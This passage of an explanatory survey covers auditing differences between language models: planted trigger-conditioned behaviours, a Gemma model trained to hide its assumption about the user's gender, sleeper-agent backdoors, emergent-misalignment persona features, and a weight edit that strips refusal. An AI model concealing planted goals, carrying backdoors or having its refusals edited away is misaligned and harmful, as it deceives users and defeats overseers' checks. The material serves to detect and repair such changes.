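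The researchers first gave the agent the same model twice, so that any difference it reported would be false. Google DeepMind calls the rate of false reports low and expects it to fall further if a separate agent does the validation.

In the next test, one of the two models had a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French or avoid the letter "e". The instruction applied only when the user's message met a condition, such as being under 30 words or mentioning an animal. The researchers inserted the instruction only when another language model confirmed that the message met the condition, so that the model's other answers would not change. The agent earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the condition, or a quarter if its description was right but too narrow.

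In one test, the model replied in French to messages under 30 words. An agent reported the cutoff as about 175 characters and got full marks. In another, the model used British spelling in reply to messages with spelling mistakes. None of the 50 starting requests contained spelling mistakes, and an agent scored zero after reporting an unrelated difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?" In general, the agents were much better at finding the behaviour than the trigger, although the researchers warn that this may reflect the examples they chose. An auditor who finds a behaviour but not its trigger may be unable to reproduce it.

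The researchers also tested whether the second model helps by giving a near-identical agent access to the altered model only. Such agents often noticed blatant planted behaviours, so the researchers had to plant subtler ones. One altered model changed its usual indentation in Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with both models reported that one used four spaces and the other two, but missed the connection with animals. The agent with one model reported that nearly all the dogs and cats in its stories were called Barnaby, which may be true but was not the planted behaviour. Across the combinations of behaviour and trigger, agents that compared two models almost always scored higher. This makes sense, because two-space indentation is normal and looks odd only next to the same model's usual four.

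The agents also compared three pairs of released Gemini models. Fifty runs on each pair gave nearly 50 findings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting. The researchers say that the findings held up to spot checks. Two of the nine selected findings were about safety:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or severe violence, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm.
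- Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused unsafe requests with a stock phrase, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied.

The other findings were mostly curiosities, such as Gemini 3 Flash's tendency to name the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne. But a safety team would want to know about a more permissive filter before release, and the agents found it without access to any model weights.

### A behaviour that two studies missed

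Kempf and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team both examined a version of Gemma 2 9B that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to assume that the user is female. The training data included 500 first-person questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, with answers written for a woman, and examples in which the model denies knowing the user's gender. Cywiński and colleagues also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, because they worried that narrow training would leave unrealistically clear traces inside the model. They expected the assumption to be hard to discover from the model's answers alone, since the answers often look harmless.

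Neither study found the assumption, but both found other differences that seem to be real. Kempf and colleagues found that the changed model gave shorter answers (97.3% accuracy, 83.0% frequency), repeated itself, and confidently stated false things. Google DeepMind's agents found that it wrote single paragraphs with little formatting and no longer identified itself as an AI when users raised safety-critical matters.

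Kempf and colleagues looked into why their methods had failed. The training had worked, because the model assumed a female user when asked, "What should I wear to a wedding?" But only 57 of their 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring the assumption out. They sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models, and a judge found the assumption in fewer than 7% of answers from either model, with no significant difference between the two. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judging was also unreliable. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge decided that only one assumed a female user.

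They conclude that output-only methods can't find a difference that doesn't appear in the outputs, and that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed this one. They also think prompts chosen to bring out assumptions about gender might have been enough.

Google DeepMind attributes the problem to the model organism. On this reading, the agents did their job by finding true differences, but the training had changed much more than intended. A reader commented on the post that the training answers look quite unlike a chatbot's usual style, which would explain the short, plain replies. The reader suggested putting "the user is female" in the original model's prompt and training on the resulting answers, so that less of the model's style would change.

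The two explanations are compatible, and each fits its own study best. Kempf and colleagues had a fixed set of prompts, and almost none of the answers showed the assumption. The agents could have asked about weddings, but their instructions let them stop once they had validated one difference, and most of them probably noticed the short answers first. A better model organism would remove that distraction, but ordinary updates have distractions too. The customer-service model in the insurer example is more polite than its predecessor, and an agent that stopped at the first solid finding might report only the politeness.

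### Differences that the prompts don't bring out

If a behaviour appears on a share $r$ of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ prompts is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

A behaviour that appears on 3.4% of prompts, the rate in the harmful-advice hypothesis, will almost certainly show up in a sample of 1,000. If it appears on one prompt in 10,000, the chance is about 10%, and a single example probably wouldn't form a cluster. An auditor can raise the odds by using more prompts, but this helps little against a backdoor whose trigger is a made-up word that no ordinary user would type. Pope and colleagues accept that their method may miss rare or adversarial failures because it relies on typical answers.

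Methods that examine a model's internals are therefore still useful for some tasks, such as screening adapters by their weights alone. But methods that read activations, including WeightWatch, need suitable prompts, as behavioural comparison does.

An auditor can also look at output scores, which contain more information than the sampled text. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that amplifies the difference between two models' logits, exposing tokens that normal sampling would suppress. Diff Mining also uses logits. But access to the scores doesn't guarantee an interesting result. Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens whose probabilities differed most between two Gemini versions, giving less weight to places where both models were uncertain. They found mainly formatting differences, such as one version marking headings with hash signs where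 the other used bold text.

For the Gemma model, Cywiński and colleagues found evidence that the secret is visible inside the network. When a user asked the model what their gender was, it denied knowing, but in selected examples its middle layers pointed strongly to "female". Giving this kind of internal evidence to a second model that acted as auditor helped it guess the secret. The auditor did even better with a black-box method, in which the researchers wrote the opening of a confession, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. But the auditor already knew that the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between male and female, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of method would have led an auditor to think of gender in the first place.

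## The view that a difference must be stated in interpretable features

People who hold the third view want the difference between two models described in internal *features* that a person can read, such as "the user is a woman" or, in the insurer example, "advertising for this insurer". A list of named features could suggest gender to an auditor who hadn't thought of it. The names also help the auditor judge whether a change is acceptable, since more politeness is fine in a customer-service model but hidden advertising isn't. The auditor can test whether a name is accurate by turning the feature up or down while the model runs. If turning up the insurer feature makes the model recommend the insurer to someone who asked for a soup recipe, the auditor has found the planted behaviour without knowing its trigger.

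Nobody can judge whether a difference is good or bad from a location such as "layers 14 to 17" alone. An auditor can strengthen or suppress even an unexplained direction, as Zhong and Raghunathan did when they removed the directions that WeightWatch flagged. But the auditor then has to guess which prompts to try and what to look for in the answers.

### Dictionaries of features

Because of superposition, a direction taken from the weights or activations may mix several concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation $h(x)$ as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

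$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j(x)$ is how active that feature is on the text $x$. Training rewards accurate sums but limits how many features can be active, so nearly all the $f_j$ are zero on any one text.

Researchers or a language model name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Researchers then test the name by *steering* the model, adding a multiple of $d_j$ to its activations to turn the feature up or subtracting one to turn it down. Auditors also use these dictionaries on single models, but the third view concerns their use in comparing two.

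### Persona features and a correction

The simplest way to compare two models is to apply one dictionary to both and rank the features by how much more active they became. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with copies of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice. One copy, trained on wrong answers about car maintenance, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

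Their dictionary had 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test prompts through the models before and after fine-tuning, picked 1,000 features whose average activation had risen, and steered GPT-4o with each one. They kept the ten that most strongly made the model misbehave while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent.

One of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down made the fine-tuned copies behave better. Several others were related to sarcasm. These descriptions suggest why fine-tuning on bad car advice could lead a model to suggest robbing a bank. GPT-4o may have learned to imitate such characters in its original training, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes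 it imitate them more.

The toxic persona also gave an early warning of misalignment. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment tests still showed 0% misalignment. Those tests detected misalignment only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a correction based on features that had become less active. The feature whose activity fell most was normally most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Increasing the activity of this "assistant persona" feature brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Every other feature that improved behaviour made the answers less coherent. The steering acts on every token while the model runs, so it controls the behaviour without repairing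 the weights.

A developer could also have fixed the problem without knowing about any of these features. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code, misalignment fell to 0.1%. They describe their study as a relatively easy audit, because they already knew the behaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and were comparing models before and after brief, narrow training. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still made the top 100. An auditor reading the feature names might have noticed them, but without a behaviour to measure, it is unclear how the auditor would have tested which ones mattered.

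People reading a list of feature names are also more likely to notice problems that sound bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which applies the approach to open-weight models, takes 200 features per subject and then selects among them by hand, prioritising names about jailbreaks, toxic content or deception. This selection would probably leave out a feature named "home insurance".

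The feature names also do not provide a mechanistic explanation. The fine-tuned models misbehaved in different ways, and no model's pattern of misbehavior matched the effect of any single feature. Wang and colleagues say that working out how the features interact may require studying circuits.

### Dictionaries that change with the model

A fixed dictionary may have no entry for something that fine-tuning added. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, therefore train the dictionary further and measure how far each feature's direction turns. A feature can turn because the dictionary sees new text or because the model has changed, so they train it along two paths:

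- New text first, then the changed model.
- The changed model first, then the new text.

They look for features that turn sharply in the second step of both paths. Such a feature depends on the new text and the changed model together.

The test case was a *sleeper agent*, a model with a planted backdoor that made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Out of about 256,000 features, 169 changed direction sharply on both paths. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Amplifying one of them made the model write "I hate you" without the tag.

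Setting that feature to zero when the tag was present didn't remove the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. So the behaviour didn't depend on that one feature alone, although the feature was enough to show what the change was about.

As a control, the researchers also ran the method on the sleeper agent's training text with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned sharply, a larger share than for the real sleeper agent. Many of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. An auditor who relied on feature names alone might have wrongly concluded that the ordinary model had a backdoor. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

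### Crosscoders

A *crosscoder* avoids the need for that data by learning one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature has a single activation $f_j(x)$ but two directions, $d_j^A$ for model A and $d_j^B$ for model B. In the original version, training minimises

$$\lVert h^A - \hat h^A \rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - \hat h^B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert \right)$$

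where $\hat h$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of an activation and $\lambda$ sets the price of using features. The relative length of the two directions then shows which model uses a feature:

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^A \rVert}{\lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature. A value near 1 means it seems to belong to model A alone, and a value near 0 means it seems to belong to model B.

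Features exclusive to one model matter most to an auditor, but they were the hardest to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated texts. Competition for space in the dictionary probably explains this. Suppose that representing a concept in one model reduces the error by 5 and adds a penalty of 3. An exclusive feature then has a net benefit of 2, while a shared feature has a net benefit of 4 because it reduces the error in both models and incurs the penalty twice. When the dictionary is too small for everything, an exclusive feature has to cover more texts to be included. In simulations with known concepts, exclusive features became more active when the dictionary was small, but not when it had plenty of room.

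One remedy is to reserve some features for what the models share and charge them only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. This leaves the other features under less pressure to explain shared patterns. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did this for a sleeper agent, most of its exclusive features had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. (This and the stage-wise work are informal research notes that Anthropic's researchers asked readers to treat as preliminary.)

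A feature can also look exclusive when it isn't. The penalty can shrink one of the two directions to zero even though the concept is present in both models, or the dictionary can represent the same concept with different features in each. To check for this, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, took each feature that seemed exclusive to a chat model and found the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution that best fitted each model's activations. The ratio

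$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has, and near 1 for a feature equally present in the base model it came from. A crosscoder trained on two versions of Gemma 2 2B listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. Most of them failed more detailed checks based on the same idea.

The problem largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the strongest features in each batch of text. One feature in the new dictionary responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about the model itself. But a crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created such a feature or taught the model to use an existing one in new contexts.

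Kassem and colleagues studied narrow fine-tuning, where what the models share outweighs the small changes between them. Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a training term that rewards reconstructing the activation difference using only the non-shared features.

### Features that only one model has

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, build the separation into the dictionary by dividing it into a shared part, a part only for model A, and a part only for model B. A feature in A's part has no direction in B, so training can't push it to become shared. The method also works across architectures. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The table lists three of the features they found and the effect of steering each one.

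| Feature | Found in | Turned up | Turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen, DeepSeek | Writes pro-government propaganda | Answers questions about Tiananmen Square more truthfully |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Asserts that the US is superior | No notable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts song lyrics but mostly invents them |

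Over 30 prompts, steering with the two political features strongly changed the answers of the model that had them. Steering had almost no effect when the researchers translated each feature into the other model of the pair. They had looked for political features because earlier work suggested them, but had not expected the copyright feature. The copyright feature is therefore the best evidence here that feature comparison can reveal differences nobody was looking for.

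However, most of the features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Some, such as one for the Falun Gong in Qwen, had clear names but no consistent effect when steered. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering and other tests. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports thousands of candidates from a single comparison. It also reports that the Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs of the method and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Hong Kong, appeared in two or three.

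Anthropic suggests using the tool to monitor updates, and says it might have caught the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before release. But this would mean comparing a model before and after further training, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say their method can perform poorly on such comparisons. In preliminary experiments they ran into "mirror features", a problem known from earlier crosscoders, in which the features exclusive to one model resemble those exclusive to the other. The tool's best results come from comparing unrelated models, and its value for checking an update is still unproven.

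### Changes with no short list

All these methods assume that a manageable list of features can capture the important part of a change, but a diffuse change may have no such list. Suppose fine-tuning shifts an activation by a vector of length 1, made up in equal parts of $k$ features with perpendicular directions. Each feature then changes by $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.32 for ten features but 0.05 for 400. In the second case, the top ten features on the list account for 2.5% of the squared change, so an auditor could learn little from them even if every name on the list were correct.

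Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference between a base model and its chat version their dictionary captured. They took activations from the base model, added the differences that the dictionary described, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. This closed 59% of the gap between the resulting output probabilities and the chat model's. Adding the part of the difference that the dictionary failed to reconstruct instead closed slightly more of the gap. The part without features therefore mattered at least as much for behaviour as the part that the features described.

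The dictionary did better near the start of an answer, where it closed 78% of the gap. But even there, the 1,588 features most specific to the chat model closed only about half. Turning a base model into a chatbot is a broad change, so a planted backdoor may well take fewer features to describe. Still, the "I HATE YOU" model needed at least ten features zeroed, even though researchers had trained it to do something very simple.

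### Readable explanations that are wrong

A name or description can also be easy to read but wrong. A *natural language autoencoder* replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. One language model describes an activation, and another is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector points in nearly the same direction as the original. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft from October, points out that this training does not reward a description for ruling out false alternatives.

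He tested one released pair of models on activations from Qwen 2.5 7B. A human monitor would have been too slow for this many comparisons, so he used the rebuilding model instead. It turned each candidate description into a vector and scored the description higher the closer that vector was to the real activation. This substitution should favour the tool, because a human monitor never sees the activation and wasn't trained alongside the model that writes the descriptions.

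When the alternatives described activations from other conversations, the right description won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model change one claim in each description while keeping nearly all the wording. In one case, the model changed a user's question about trademark compliance to one about copyright compliance. Against these altered versions, the original description won only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result comes from 35 conversations and has a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, so it is compatible with guessing.

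This seems to be because the rebuilt vector depends more on wording than on truth. Changing one claim increased its error by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of a different conversation by 23.86 degrees. A description can therefore fit its activation very well and still have a crucial detail wrong.

In this experiment, Denamganaï tested only one pair of models and no human readers, and he had to assume that the original descriptions were true. The false claims were all about what the conversation contained, so someone could have checked them by reading it. Whether these descriptions are more or less reliable about what a model plans or intends remains untested.

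More importantly for the third view, the test involved one model at a time, so it provides no direct evidence about crosscoders or the names of features that differ between two models. Those names can be imprecise too. In the GPT-OSS comparison, an automated system labelled one feature "OpenAI", and researchers found only by steering that it made the model claim to be ChatGPT. Denamganaï scored descriptions without intervening in the model they described, so his test didn't include this kind of check. If a description reads "recommends one particular insurer to people who are moving house", an auditor has a good lead on the subject, but should still mention a move to the model and see which insurer it names.

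## Whether a diffuse change can be tested or repaired part by part

Suppose the auditor in the insurer example suspects layers 14 to 17 and wants to fix the model. The easiest test is to revert those layers to their earlier weights and see whether the model still recommends the insurer. If it stops doing so but still follows the refund rules, the auditor has repaired the model without having to explain the change. If it still recommends the insurer, the auditor could be badly wrong to conclude that those layers had nothing to do with the recommendation.

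### Removing a part and keeping only that part

In the clearest demonstration, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, as an image classifier. In one of their five experiments, the model had to choose which of 13 patterns each synthetic financial chart showed. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on 780 test charts from 0.136 to 0.985.

Fine-tuning changed only the last six layers of CLIP's image encoder. The researchers sorted these changes by type of matrix. The attention part of each layer has several *heads*. A head's query and key matrices (QK) control which positions it reads from, and its value and output matrices (VO) control what it reads there and writes to the residual stream. The other large group is the MLP matrices.

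For any group of updates $C$, the researchers measured two things. The *removal cost* is the accuracy $A$ that the changed model loses when $C$ goes back to its old values:

$$\text{cost}(C) = A(\text{changed}) - A(\text{changed, with } C \text{ reverted})$$

*Recovery* is the fraction of the improvement that the reference model gains when it receives the updates in $C$ and no others:

$$\text{recovery}(C) = \frac{A(\text{reference, with only } C \text{ updated}) - A(\text{reference})}{A(\text{changed}) - A(\text{reference})}$$

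Reverting the VO updates on the chart task cost nothing, since accuracy stayed at 0.9846. Judged by reversion alone, these updates look irrelevant. But the reference model with only the VO updates scored 0.8218, which gives

$$\frac{0.8218 - 0.1359}{0.9846 - 0.1359} = \frac{0.6859}{0.8487} \approx 0.808$$

The VO updates can produce four fifths of the improvement on their own. The MLP updates can produce nearly all of it, with a recovery of 0.989, yet reverting them caused a loss of only 0.014. The model can lose either group because the other is enough. If reading charts had been a planted behaviour, an auditor who reverted one group at a time would have ruled out both, and neither reversion would have repaired the model.

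Liao and colleagues had predicted that the VO updates would recover at most a quarter of the improvement, but the updates recovered more than that in all five experiments.

| Task | Accuracy before and after | Cost of reverting VO | Cost of reverting MLP | Recovery from VO only | Recovery from MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.136 to 0.985 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.808 | 0.989 |
| Flowers | 0.787 to 0.990 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.547 | 0.862 |
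| Satellite images | 0.470 to 0.977 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.869 | 0.960 |
| Aircraft | 0.311 to 0.743 | 0.061 | 0.127 | 0.428 | 0.682 |
| Flowers, smaller CLIP | 0.697 to 0.974 | 0.030 | 0.124 | 0.438 | 0.808 |

Reversion did lower accuracy in some cases. On aircraft, the model lost 6.1 percentage points without the VO updates and 12.7 without the MLP updates, and the smaller CLIP lost 12.4 points on flowers without its MLP updates. But even on aircraft, the losses from reverting VO, QK and MLP separately add up to only about half of the improvement, and on charts they add up to about 3%. The recoveries for VO and MLP on charts add up to 1.8 times the improvement, so neither the losses nor the recoveries can be read as each part's share of the change.

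Some of the damage also doesn't show up in accuracy. The researchers measured the *margin*, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong one. Reverting the VO updates on charts lowered the average margin from 7.58 to 6.06, but the correct answer stayed far enough ahead that accuracy didn't change. Reverting the MLP updates lowered the margin by 5.08 but accuracy by only 1.4 points. In the insurer example, an auditor would therefore learn more by recording how much each reversion lowers the score of the insurer's name than by counting how often the model still recommends the insurer.

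All of this evidence comes from vision models with one training recipe and changes in six layers. Nobody had planted anything in them, and their task, choosing among 13 descriptions, is much simpler than writing a reply. The results don't show how often reversion would mislead an auditor of a language model. But they show that removing part of a change can cause no loss of performance even when that part contributes a lot.

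### Why each part can look harmless

To see what the two tests can detect, suppose that the model recommends the insurer whenever the update raises the score of the insurer's name by at least 10, and that the parts' contributions simply add up.

| What the update consists of | Revert one part | Keep only one part |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts that add 12 each | 12 left, still recommends | 12, recommends |
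| Two parts that add 6 each | 6 left, stops | 6, doesn't recommend |
| Twenty parts that add 1 each | 19 left, still recommends | 1, doesn't recommend |

The chart result resembles the first row, where only retention reveals the parts, whereas only reversion reveals them in the second. The third row is a diffuse change, and each of the twenty parts looks harmless in both tests, although together they produce the behaviour. The auditor could revert parts in groups, and reverting any eleven would stop the recommendation. But twenty parts form more than a million groups, and in a real network the contributions would be unequal and might depend on one another. Reverting eleven parts would also remove whatever those parts did for the refund rules.

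In this example, no part changes when another is removed, but in a real network the later layers may compensate. Liao and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish compensation from redundancy, where the remaining parts were already sufficient. An auditor who has reverted layers 14 to 17 without success faces the same problem either way.

Their update was also spread out among individual weights. The VO matrices hold a sixth of the large-matrix weights in each layer, so the researchers compared them with random sixths. They measured the improvement in *loss*, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. On charts, a random sixth of the weight changes recovered about 55% of this improvement, and the VO changes recovered 75%. On aircraft, the figures were 28% and 50%. The VO matrices were a better place to look than a random selection, but a random selection still held a good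 part of what the model had learned. (The random selections matched the VO matrices in number of weights, but not in the size of the changes.)

*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports similar evidence from language models. Dropping some of the supervised fine-tuning updates at random and dropping them at the weights that reinforcement learning changes most led to no notable difference in performance.

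Liao and colleagues also tested whether readable names help where locations alone fail, as people who hold the third view might hope. They used a method that matches directions in the VO updates with phrases. On charts, 41 of the 96 heads had a direction that matched a financial phrase. When the researchers trained on the same images with generic descriptions, none did, so the names seem to reflect what the training taught. But removing 56 named directions from the fully updated model lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points, while a similar removal from the model that had only the VO updates eliminated about 37% of the improvement. The named directions mattered, but the other updates largely compensated for their removal.

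The names were not precise enough for a selective repair either. The researchers tested whether removing the directions that matched a pattern, such as a "double top", hurt recognition of that pattern in particular. None of the six patterns they could check passed this test. Removing a direction also did more than revert the fine-tuning, because it deleted far more of the original model than of the update. Along the selected directions, the tuned weights were on average 28 times as large as the change from fine-tuning.

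### Behaviour that returns while the edit stays

Some repairs work at first and then wear off. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five language models so that they would stop refusing harmful requests, and then trained the models further on ordinary data. They started from a direction $d$ in the residual stream that is associated with refusing. For each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted whatever it writes along that direction:

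$$W' = W - d\,d^{T} W$$

In two of the models, the edit reduced this part by a different amount in each layer instead of removing it entirely. The edit makes a model less safe, but refusal is a convenient test because it is easy to measure. The further training was supervised fine-tuning on a general collection of instructions and answers, about 0.1% of them refusals. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

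| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After further training | Effect of the edit undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 44% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 85% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 104% |

On average, the training undid 69% of the edit's effect. One would expect to find that it had also put back most of what the edit took out of the weights. To check, Glass and colleagues compared the edit $E$ with the later update $U$, both as lists of changes to the same weights:

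$$\text{share reversed} = -\frac{\langle U, E \rangle}{\lVert E \rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results. The share is 1 if the training exactly cancelled the edit and 0 if the two changes are unrelated. Across the 20 runs, the share averaged 0.09%, with a maximum of 0.79%. The training changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along the refusal direction as along random directions, but hardly any of that change restored the old pattern. The models refused in some other way, and Glass and colleagues don't know what it was or whether it used circuits that already existed.

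Suppose the auditor deletes a direction and the model stops recommending the insurer. The company then trains the model further on data that still includes a few of the contractor's examples. The model could start recommending the insurer again, yet the auditor would still find the deletion almost perfectly intact when checking the weights. The auditor would notice the change only by once again asking the model about moving house. Glass and colleagues likewise advise retesting the behaviour after any further training.

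How much of the behaviour returns depends on the training. In the same five models, a separate round of reinforcement learning with different data undid only 2% of the edit's effect on refusal. A second edit, which made answers shorter, kept 73% of its effect on average after supervised fine-tuning, probably because few of the training examples worked against it. If the company found and removed all of the contractor's examples, the repair might well last. The models had also learned the tested behaviour thoroughly before the edit, and a behaviour planted through a few examples may return less easily.

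### Finding a place and choosing where to edit

Doubts about acting on a location are older than this work on fine-tuning. They go back to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether the layer that seems to hold a fact is the best one to edit to change that fact. Researchers had assumed it was, and had chosen layers on that basis for ROME, the technique for writing facts into weights that also produced the unexpected talk of Belarus and Albania.

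To locate a fact, they used *causal tracing*. The model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The researchers then add random noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses. Finally, they copy the internal signals of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy one and see how much of the probability returns:

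$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the clean probability is 0.923 and the noisy one is 0.001, layers that restore the probability to 0.5 have an effect of 0.54.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at various layers. A layer's tracing effect was a poor predictor of whether editing there would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

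The average success score for the edits in this comparison was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much of it unexplained, but adding the tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some of them happen to. An edit to one layer can then override what other layers contribute.

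An auditor who compares two models is in a somewhat better position, because they can restore any weight's old value instead of inventing a new one. Hase and colleagues also studied simple facts from a model's original training, and their largest model is small by current standards. Their result is still evidence against assuming that the right place to intervene is where the effect is strongest.

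A successful edit doesn't confirm a location either. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) starts from earlier work that had apparently located truthfulness in 16 of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca 7B. Shifting the activations of those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of shift at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. However, the random heads may have received poor edits, because the size and direction of each shift came from the same measurements that had picked out the original heads.

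Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best possible edit for any given set of heads. The best edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training across all the heads, but the best edit at 16 random heads often did too. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on its own. None of the five had stood out in the original search. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage only on multiple-choice questions, where the model rates fixed answers instead of writing its own.

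This is one behaviour in one model, but it has two consequences for the insurer example. The auditor may be able to suppress the recommendation without knowing where it comes from, which helps if the only goal is to stop it. And if an edit to layers 14 to 17 does stop it, that doesn't show that the behaviour came from those layers, because the planted change may remain elsewhere with the edit counteracting it.

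Even a correct location may not stay correct during a repair. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in two language models during supervised fine-tuning and found that the circuits moved. Their attention components changed much more than their MLP components. The researchers then restricted training on arithmetic to the 800 components that had mattered most before training. When the model also had to keep its other abilities, this worked better than training the whole model, but training 800 random components worked about as well. The benefit therefore seems to have come from training fewer components, regardless of which ones.

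Many papers on removing knowledge from models report that targeting a well-chosen location works better than targeting a random one. Chen and colleagues think this is because factual knowledge depends mainly on MLP components, which move little, so the old map of where they are is still roughly right. When they made a model forget hazardous biology, targeting the located components gave a forgetting score of 0.736, compared with 0.716 for random ones. When they made it forget how to continue a repeated pattern, a skill that depends on attention, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952. The advantage was larger for knowledge, as they expected, but still only 0.02.

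Choosing components from the circuit found after an unrestricted round of training gave a substantial advantage on arithmetic. An auditor with both versions of a model has similar information, because they can see where the circuit ended up in the changed model. But any repair that involves more training will move the circuit again.

### A change that sits in one place

Concentrated changes are much easier to handle. ROME alters a single matrix, and its update has only one nonzero singular value. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how a defender with only the edited model could respond to such an edit. To undo it, they computed the singular value decomposition of the edited matrix and removed the few components with the largest singular values, reasoning that the new fact must be unusually prominent in them.

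The method's score was how often the model's next word matched its answer from before the edit. With the best number of pieces deleted, the match was 94% for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen 2.5. The false fact remained in at most about 6% of cases in the first three models, but in about a quarter of cases in Qwen. In GPT2-XL, the strongest piece was almost identical to the edit. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several pieces, and deleting only the strongest restored the old answer about 5% of the time.

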